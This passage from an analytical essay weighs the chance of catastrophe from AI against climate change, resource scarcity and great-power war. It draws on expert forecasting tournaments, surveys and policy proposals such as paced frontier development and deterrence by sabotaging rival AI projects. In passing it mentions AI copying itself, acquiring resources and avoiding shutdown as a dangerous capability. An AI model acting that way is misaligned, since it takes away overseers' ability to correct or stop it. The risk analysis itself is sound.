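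As with war, the low and high columns exaggerate the range of reasonable estimates. The middle column depends heavily on the premise about how hard alignment will be. A reader who gave that premise a probability of 10% instead of 40% would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control from 6.9% to 1.7%.

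## Ranking the two sides with expert forecasts

Estimates built up one condition at a time give similar chances of global catastrophe by 2100, at about 4.9% for climate change, scarcity and great-power war together and 4.4% for AI. For extinction, the figures are about 0.005% and 1.7%. These estimates rely so much on judgement that it makes sense to check them against other people's forecasts. Those forecasts give the chance of a particular disaster, usually by a given date, whereas the Lancet Commission's ranking measured avoidable ill health.

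### The main estimates

The most quoted figures are Toby Ord's from *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and "other environmental damage". *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that the last category includes overpopulation, biodiversity loss and running out of critical resources, so it is the nearest match for scarcity. Ord has since said that the climate risk looks lower than he thought and the nuclear risk higher.

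*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The researchers did not estimate the risk from nuclear war or climate change, so their answers don't show whether AI is the greater risk.

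The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which last covered catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. In February, 59 people due to attend a 2026 summit on existential risk also gave estimates, but they did not separate AI from other causes.

In the table, a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, except in 2008, when the threshold was a billion deaths. The group figures are medians. The figures from before 2026 show what people believed about AI before the systems of the past year existed.

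| Date and who answered | Outcome | By | AI | Other risks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, conference attendees | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 5% | Nuclear war 10% | History |
| | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | Nuclear war 1% | History |
| 2020, Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | Nuclear war, climate and other environmental damage 0.1% each | History |
| 2022, superforecasters | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | Nuclear weapons 4% | History |
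| | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Nuclear weapons 0.074% | History |
| 2022, experts in each field | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | Nuclear weapons 8% | History |
| | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Nuclear weapons 0.55% | History |
| 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power | No date | 5% | – | History |
| 2026, AI experts, if progress is slow | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2% | – | Current |
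| 2026, AI experts, if progress is rapid | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 10% | All causes, including AI, 15% | Current |
| 2026, summit attendees | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 2100 | – | All causes, including AI, 25% | Current |

### How the tournament worked

The tournament is the best source for comparing AI with nuclear war, because the same organisers asked about both in the same way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they worked:

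1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions and revised again.

In a fourth stage, the merged teams considered one another's arguments before giving their final answers. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

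The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, as Hadshar explains in an analysis written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best earned the most. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

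Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of debate. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a wrong forecast for 2100 would not embarrass them any time soon.

### Nuclear war against AI

Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a risk of global catastrophe but below AI as a risk of extinction, which the tournament defined as a human population under 5,000. However, the ranking for extinction depends on the date the forecast runs to.

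| Superforecasters' median | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A longer forecast period usually supports the ranking claim, but here it puts AI ahead on extinction risk. Superforecasters in 2022 expected advanced AI to arrive late and placed almost none of its risk before 2030, which makes the 2030 column the most out of date.

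The two rankings are consistent because the forecasters thought that very few nuclear catastrophes would kill everyone. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives about one extinction for every 54 nuclear catastrophes, compared with one for every six AI catastrophes. The teams argued that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare places such as remote Pacific islands. Some argued similarly that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt down people in remote areas. Others replied that an AI might use up resources that people everywhere need, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

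Experts ranked AI first for both catastrophe and extinction. However, the AI forecasts come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear forecasts from 13 nuclear specialists, and people may choose a field because its dangers worry them. This makes no difference to the nuclear catastrophe figure, since experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%, but they put nuclear extinction at 0.19%, about a third of the specialists' figure.

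The forecasts about nuclear weapons do not match great-power war exactly, because they include a war between India and Pakistan and leave out conventional and biological warfare between great powers. This can matter a lot. Respondents to the 2008 survey gave nuclear war a 1% chance of causing extinction but gave wars of all kinds 4%, close to their 5% for AI.

### The reversal test

If a forecast ranks AI first, dividing its AI figure by the sum of the others shows how many times interactions would have to multiply the other risks for them to equal AI. Ord's three figures add up to 0.3%, so climate change, scarcity and war would have to make one another about 33 times as dangerous to equal his 10% for AI. For comparison, doubling the yearly chance of great-power war would make a resulting global catastrophe only about 1.7 times as likely.

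| Forecast | AI | Other side | Multiplication needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 10% | 0.3% | 33 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 times |
| Experts, extinction | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 times |
| Experts, global catastrophe | 12% | 8% | 1.5 times |
| Superforecasters, global catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | None |

The tournament had no question on the chance of a climate or scarcity catastrophe, so its "other side" is nuclear weapons alone. Adding the earlier estimates of 0.8% for climate change and 0.3% for scarcity would lower the experts' ratio of AI risk to other risks from 1.5 to 1.3, and would barely change the extinction rows.

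Ord's result looks the most decisive, but it is fragile. He warned that each of his numbers could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure were three times too high and the others three times too low, the other side would need to grow 3.7 times to match AI, down from 33. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that margin surprisingly confident, and adds that it is unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes misuse, or AI that upsets the nuclear balance. Replacing the 0.1% for war with Ord's broader figure of 1.7 percentage points for great-power war also narrows the gap, because the other side then totals 1.9% and would need to grow only 5.3 times. Some of the 1.7 points is itself AI risk, so this is close to the best case on Ord's numbers for ranking the other side above AI.

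The tournament's estimate that AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction deserves more trust. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same ratio, even though they disagreed eightfold about the chance of extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This likely explains the agreement, since a forecaster who sees the world as fragile raises every estimate and leaves the ranking much the same. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the participants had seen earlier estimates such as Ord's before they answered.

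The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to only 0.47%. If the remaining 0.53 percentage points all came from climate change, scarcity and conventional war, the ranking would reverse. That seems unlikely, because it is hard to see how any of these could kill everyone. The gap may instead arise because medians need not add up, and because people often choose round numbers like 1% when they are unsure.

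The forecasts support ranking AI first as an extinction risk much more firmly than they support any ranking for global catastrophe. Two groups that had spent months discussing the same questions ranked the dangers of global catastrophe in opposite orders.

### The effect of faster AI progress

The newest forecasts suggest that which side is more likely to cause a global catastrophe depends on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of directly causing a global catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and a 10% chance in the rapid one.

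The institute also calculated, for each expert, AI's share of the total risk of global catastrophe. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. AI would therefore be about twice as dangerous as all other causes combined if progress were rapid, but less than half as dangerous if it were slow. Those other causes include pandemics, which are not part of the ranking claim.

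Progress will probably fall between these scenarios. AI that helps to solve long-open problems in mathematics is already more than an assistant, but robots are still far from matching people at most physical work. If AI's share rose evenly from 30% to 67% as progress sped up, it would pass 50% just after the midpoint between the scenarios. It would overtake the combined share of the ranking claim's three threats before reaching 50%, because pandemics account for part of the rest.

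Some experts on the panel thought the question was becoming hard to answer because, they argued, AI is now so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is difficult to imagine. Others rejected this view and treated the main non-AI dangers as serious on their own. The two groups might therefore disagree about whether to count a given nuclear war as an AI catastrophe.

The tournament's participants also gave higher estimates when a later survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that could fully replace human labour) would appear by 2070. Superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and under this assumption they put the chance of extinction at 1%. Experts' estimates rose from 2% to 6%. The later question did not require AI to be the cause of the extinction, so the increases are only a rough guide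 to how much the assumption raised their estimates of the risk from AI.

### Track records

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be scored yet, but some of the tournament's short-range questions can. The outcomes of 38 were known by September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. On three language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

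All four results depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are much weaker evidence for the experts' view of AI than four independent results, which would favour it by about 65 to one. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

The participants, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group predicted. These errors could mean that the participants were a little too relaxed about climate change, although neither technology has much effect on global emissions yet.

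In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had passed that figure by July.

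Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, but underestimated AI's progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. They were forecasting a single year, which is much easier than forecasting three years ahead.

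Superforecasters' record on AI is a good reason to distrust their dates but a weaker reason to raise their estimate of the danger, because a forecaster can be wrong about when AI will win a medal and still be right that the danger is low. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk in 2100. People who did best at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well they predict other forecasters' answers, did give lower risks, and the top fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088%. But they beat the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years.

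### Who answers and how the question is worded

All of these panels are partly self-selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end, so the experts who stayed may have been those who found the subject most pressing. The summit's median of 25% comes from people who mostly work on preventing these disasters. They have studied the subject more than almost anyone, but few people who thought the risk negligible would have attended.

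Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million, about 1.5 million times smaller, among those who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, but even a thousandth of it would exceed most of the differences between their forecasts.

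AI researchers' forecasts can also be inconsistent. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median forecast was 5% for extinction or a similar disaster caused by AI in general. Other researchers in the survey gave a median of 10% for the same disaster caused by people's inability to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

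Karger, who directs research at the institute, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that nobody yet knows how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers as long as the wording inflates both estimates equally. It would be misleading if vivid stories about AI raised the AI estimate more than vivid stories about nuclear war raised the other.

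### Why sceptics and the concerned disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it, to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. They read and debated for eight weeks, with the sceptics spending a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

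The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the two sides simply misunderstanding each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The best question they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

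Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. If the risk were the same every year, 30% over a thousand years would mean about 2.7% by 2100.

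The researchers also found evidence for the last explanation, a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning. More debate is unlikely to settle such a disagreement, but events might. The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance that testers would find those dangerous abilities by 2030, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk roughly tenfold.

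The concerned group said that a declared war between major powers, lasting at least a year, would greatly change its estimate of AI risk. Karger suggested that such a war might lead governments to invest heavily in AI, as the Second World War led them to build the atomic bomb.

A risk can deserve priority even if forecasters think it is unlikely. When the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters favoured nuclear risk only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on existential risk.

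### How the public ranks the threats

The public used to fear nuclear war more than AI, though not in every survey. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 70% thought it at least somewhat likely that nuclear war would end the human race, and 44% thought the same of AI, which ranked seventh out of nine threats, behind asteroids. In the tournament's 2022 survey, members of the public gave nuclear war and AI each a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

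Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) says AI has quickly overtaken climate change in global discussion.

Neither is a ranking, because people can be very concerned about AI but more concerned about nuclear war, and they may talk about AI more because it is newer. The public also expects less harm from AI than specialists do, at least for smaller disasters. In the 2026 panel, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62%, and superforecasters, who are usually less pessimistic than experts, gave 70%.

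## Checking whether the present course must end badly and whether AI would change it

Even someone who ranks AI as the smaller danger has reason to accept it only if the present course is certain to end badly, AI would change that, and nothing safer would do the same.

### How certain, and how soon

Any danger with a constant hazard rate strikes eventually. Suppose the chance that civilisation ends is 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000.

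| Period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.0% |
| 1,000 years | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 63% |
| 100,000 years | 99.995% |

Disaster is almost certain in the last row, but a child born today would have about a 99% chance of living a full life without seeing it. Bach's doubts about how long humanity will last belong in that row. They may be a reason to make the world safer over the coming centuries, but not to hurry this decade.

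The acceptance claim is urgent only if the annual chance of collapse is much higher than estimated. A 95% chance of collapse by 2100 would require a chance of about 4% a year for 74 years. The middle estimates for climate change, scarcity and great-power war give a combined 1.7% chance by 2100, or roughly 0.023% a year, so they would have to be about 170 times too low. The high estimates for all three give a 14% chance. Engineered pandemics and other dangers add to this, but Ord counted those too, and his figures imply only about a 7% chance of existential catastrophe over a century from everything except AI.

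All these numbers rest heavily on judgement and could be several times too low. The main published support for thinking the present course is nearly certain to end badly is the recalibrated World3 model, but the data do not establish the collapse it projects. Bach also told The Inside View that predictions 50 years ahead are usually terrible, which is as much a reason to doubt confident pessimism as confident optimism.

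If the hazard falls over time, disaster may never happen. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and people reduce it by 1% of its current value every year. Over all future years, the yearly chances add up to 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1, so the chance that disaster ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. Eventual disaster is certain only if the yearly chances add up without limit, which happens if the hazard stays above some level greater than zero or falls too slowly.

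People have reduced several large hazards. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and health workers had eradicated it by 1980, with the United States and the Soviet Union cooperating during the Cold War. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. The agency still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Hazards can also rise again, as the end of New START shows, so the record doesn't show that progress is steady or that ruin is certain.

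### Whether survivors could rebuild

Bach's "dead" includes a collapse from which people later recover, so the chance of recovery affects how bad the present course really is.

Luisa Rodriguez, who has written a series of articles on the question, is fairly optimistic. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she argues that catastrophes usually leave some regions largely untouched, and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. If the population grew by 1% a year, which is quick for a society without modern medicine, 300 people would become eight billion in about 1,700 years. At 0.1%, which is closer to the average for the farming age, it would take about 17,000 years.

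Small groups often die out, but if there are many of them, at least one is likely to survive. If a catastrophe left 80 groups and each had a 90% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups fail independently. A long nuclear winter or a new disease could strike them all, making extinction much more likely.

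Rodriguez's study covers only whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction. It does not estimate the chance that survivors would remain stuck without industry, which is the harder question. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently within a few thousand years of the last ice age, which suggests that survivors would farm again. The industrial revolution began only once, but survivors of a modern collapse would know that engines, vaccines and electric power were possible.

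The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans, and the survivors kept their farms, laws and universities going. Rome shrank from about a million people to some tens of thousands and did not pass a million again until the 1930s, but other cities had long overtaken it by then. In both cases people could trade with and learn from places that had not collapsed, which might not be possible after a global disaster. The 10% chance of no recovery used in the nuclear war estimates is therefore a guess, though the historical record gives little reason to think that collapse is usually permanent.

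### Whether AI would cut emissions and ease scarcity

AI has already helped with research relevant to climate and energy. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind and in Switzerland trained an AI system to control the superheated plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model from 2023, beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Better forecasts give people time to leave before a storm and help grid operators predict wind and solar power.

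The gains in materials are harder to judge. In 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 380,000 new stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or superconductors. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample the following year and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even when a prediction is good, it takes years of further work before anyone can manufacture the material cheaply.

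The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. These savings depend on energy companies adopting the tools, and the companies told the IEA that the biggest barrier was a lack of digital skills.

AI also uses a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency's latest projection is that data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about double the present level (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). According to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026), gas will by then supply about 60% of the electricity for large American data centres, and coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. Simple tasks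 now need far less energy than they used to, but people increasingly ask AI to make videos or carry out long projects, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short written answer.

Even so, data centres are too small to determine how much the climate warms. The thousand terawatt-hours they would use is 3.6 exajoules, less than a third of the possible savings. The IEA expects their emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes a year in 2035. If they emitted that much every year until 2100, the total would be less than six months of the world's current emissions. By UNEP's rule that five years of current emissions add 0.1°C, this would add under 0.01°C of warming, and ten times as much would add less than 0.1°C.

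Economic growth could matter more. The agency calculates that if AI speeds up growth, it could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, which might cancel the whole 3% saving. It concludes that energy policy and energy technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth. On this evidence, existing and foreseeable AI tools would raise or lower the world's emissions by a few per cent. Hassabis hopes for much more from future systems, whose effect nobody can measure yet.

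How much advanced AI could help depends on whether people lack knowledge or agreement. In its 2023 roadmap to net-zero emissions, the IEA estimated that about 35% of the cuts needed by 2050 would come from technologies not yet on the market, such as new ways of making steel and cement. AI could help to invent those. The other 65% would come from technologies that people could already buy, so most of the cuts depend on people deciding to use them.

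Knowledge can sometimes make agreement unnecessary, though. Suppose coal power costs a country $50 per megawatt-hour and clean power costs $60. Burning the coal does $40 of damage, but nearly all of it falls on other countries, so the government chooses coal. If cheaper batteries cut the price of clean power to $45, the government would switch in its own interest, without a treaty. Something similar happened in 2026. Evans reports that COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, failed to adopt an electrification goal, yet many countries were electrifying faster because the Hormuz crisis had made imported fuel look unsafe.

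Hassabis therefore has a good case that technology can succeed where negotiation has failed. But solar panels became cheap through decades of subsidy, research and mass production, without advanced AI. Some remedies will also always need international agreement. Removing carbon dioxide from the air, for example, costs money and benefits everyone, so no country gains by paying for more than its share, however good the technology is.

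The same is true of scarcity. AI could find new ore deposits or design magnets that need no rare earths, which would weaken a supplier's power over its customers within a decade or two, but AI could not have persuaded Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Meanwhile, the AI industry adds to demand for critical minerals and electrical equipment, some of which come from a few producers, mainly in China.

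### Whether AI would make war less likely

AI might help governments settle disputes. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI mediator to draft statements that groups of British people with opposing political views could accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, and the participants had much less to lose than governments would in a dispute over Taiwan.

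Verifying treaties is a more promising use of AI. States often refuse inspections because inspectors may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could examine code and commands inside a rival's data centre and report only whether the work broke the rules. A similar tool might one day help to count warheads without revealing their design. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, so it would not help a government that suspected its rival of tampering with it. The obstacle is also sometimes political rather than technical. The United States and Russia knew how to inspect each other's missiles under New START, but stopped for political reasons.

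Better information would help most with wars that begin because each side misjudges the other's strength or intentions, and much less with the commitment problem that worries Clare.

Advanced AI could create a commitment problem of that kind. Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (who founded the data company Scale AI) describe what might follow if one state seemed close to a "strategic monopoly", a lead large enough to let it dictate to every other state. Its rivals would be in danger whether or not it kept control of its AI, so they might attack while they still could. Similar thinking led the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, to propose preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and American officials to consider crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

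*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat could keep the peace. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, every state knows that rivals will disable any project that threatens to dominate them, so none tries. Rivals would start with spying and secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally a wider war. The paper recommends building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each step means.

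It is doubtful that this would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also favours deterrence, because it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, a rival could deter them only by threatening missile strikes. A state would also have to judge how close its rival was to a decisive lead. A test explosion showed that a country had built a nuclear weapon, but a model that had just become good enough to design its own successors might give no outward sign. Leaders might therefore strike too early out of fear, or too late to make any difference.

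The benefits and dangers of AI would probably come at different times. Suppose that rivalry over AI doubles the yearly chance of great-power war for ten years, and that AI then helps to keep the peace. If we start from Clare's figure of a one in three chance of war over 30 years, AI would have to halve the yearly chance for the next 20 years to bring the total back to one in three. If it cut the yearly chance by only a quarter, the 30-year total would be about 38%. Over a century the later benefit would matter more, provided it lasted.

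AI could also end great-power war by leaving only one great power. Few advocates of AI as a route to peace want this outcome, because a state with unchallengeable AI could become a permanent tyranny.

### More than two options

Governments and companies have at least four options and can combine several of them. People who argue for accepting AI often present only a choice between building it and continuing as before.

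| Course | What it offers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | The earliest benefits | Least time to find and correct failures |
| Slower development | Most of the same benefits, later | Rivals may not slow down |
| Specialised AI without general superintelligence | Tools for energy, materials and forecasting | Someone has to draw and enforce the line |
| Direct spending on climate and arms control | Smaller dangers, with no new one added | Money cannot replace political will |

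**Slower development.** *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a middle way between not building AI, which would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it recklessly fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require companies at the frontier to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human guidance.

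Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, but Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and will try waiting 14 days before using each frontier model for research on more capable ones.

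These delays are short. If five more generations of models separated today's systems from superintelligence, waiting 90 days after each would add about 15 months. That could be valuable if researchers were close to solving a problem, but it would help little if the problem needed another decade of work. The delays would matter most if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a new generation would otherwise arrive every few weeks.

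Critics also ask who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. A law would partly answer this objection, because a regulator would enforce the limits. Passing one will be difficult, however. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

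The most serious difficulty is international. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so the United States could slow down alone only while its lead lasted. Amodei would keep export controls on chips while seeking agreement with China on safety. He welcomes a hotline that the two governments have set up for reporting incidents, but a hotline is much less than a treaty. Still, the objection applies much more strongly to stopping for decades than to slowing down by a year.

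Most of the documented gains for climate came from specialised AI systems that do one job. A weather model poses no risk of seeking money or power, or of resisting being switched off. Fusion, batteries and superconductors are high on Hassabis's list, and all are well-defined scientific problems, so specialised systems might deliver a good part of what he hopes for.

Specialised AI would probably help more slowly than general AI, because it needs people to read the literature, write the code and plan the experiments, all of which general systems can do. A limit on general AI would also be difficult to enforce, because companies use the same chips and many of the same methods for both kinds. Specialised AI avoids most of the risk of losing control but only some of the risk of misuse, since a model that designs medicines might also help to design poisons.

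The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, mostly on data centres, and the International Energy Agency expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Clean energy already receives more than that, about $2 trillion a year worldwide, though little of it goes to poor countries. Arms control receives far less. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a regular budget of roughly half a billion dollars or less, which is under a thousandth of what the technology companies are expected to spend in 2026.

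Money can pay for safer command systems, better early warning and stocks of food for a nuclear winter. A country can do much of this without a rival's consent, and none of it requires building superintelligence first. But no budget can make Russia or China sign a treaty, and more inspectors would not have saved New START.

### Why a sure loss makes a gamble attractive

People who believe that they face certain ruin may accept a bad gamble for psychological reasons. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between imaginary losses in Israeli pounds, at a time when 3,000 pounds was about a typical family's monthly income. The options were:

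- lose 3,000 for certain; or
- take an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing nothing.

Out of 95 people, 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000. Most people therefore avoided risk over gains but sought it over losses.

Another version shows how much the choice depended on one loss being certain. Kahneman and Tversky divided both probabilities by four, so that people chose between a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000. With neither loss certain, only 42% chose the larger possible loss. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should answer both versions the same way, because dividing both chances by the same number does not change which option is better.

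"Per default, we are dead" describes the present course as a sure loss, the wording most likely to make a gamble attractive. The gamble might appeal much less to the same person if the present course were described as having a few per cent chance of collapse this century. The experiment does not show that Bach reasons this way, and choices about imaginary sums of money are very different from choices about the future of civilisation. But it does give a reason to check whether the loss is certain before relying on an intuition about what to risk.

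Taking a gamble to avoid a sure loss can be rational. A patient who will die within a month without surgery should usually accept an operation that kills 40% of patients, if no safer treatment exists. A trader who would be bankrupted by a sure loss of 3,000 may sensibly risk losing 4,000 instead, because the gamble offers a 20% chance of avoiding bankruptcy and the larger debt would make little difference.

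These gambles make sense because the sure loss is already about as bad as the worst result of the gamble. That would be true of AI if the present course were certain to end in extinction. It is much less true if the present course leads at worst to a collapse from which people would probably recover, while AI could kill everyone or take power permanently. Those who chose to gamble on AI would also be risking other people's lives.

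The odds matter too, and so does whether people can improve them. The patient's 40% is fixed on the day of the operation, but Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how people build it. If he is right, accepting today's odds without trying to improve them is a mistake even if the bet is a good one. A patient can wait for a better surgeon if he has years to live, but not if he has only a month.

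## Deciding when humanity's survival is the only goal

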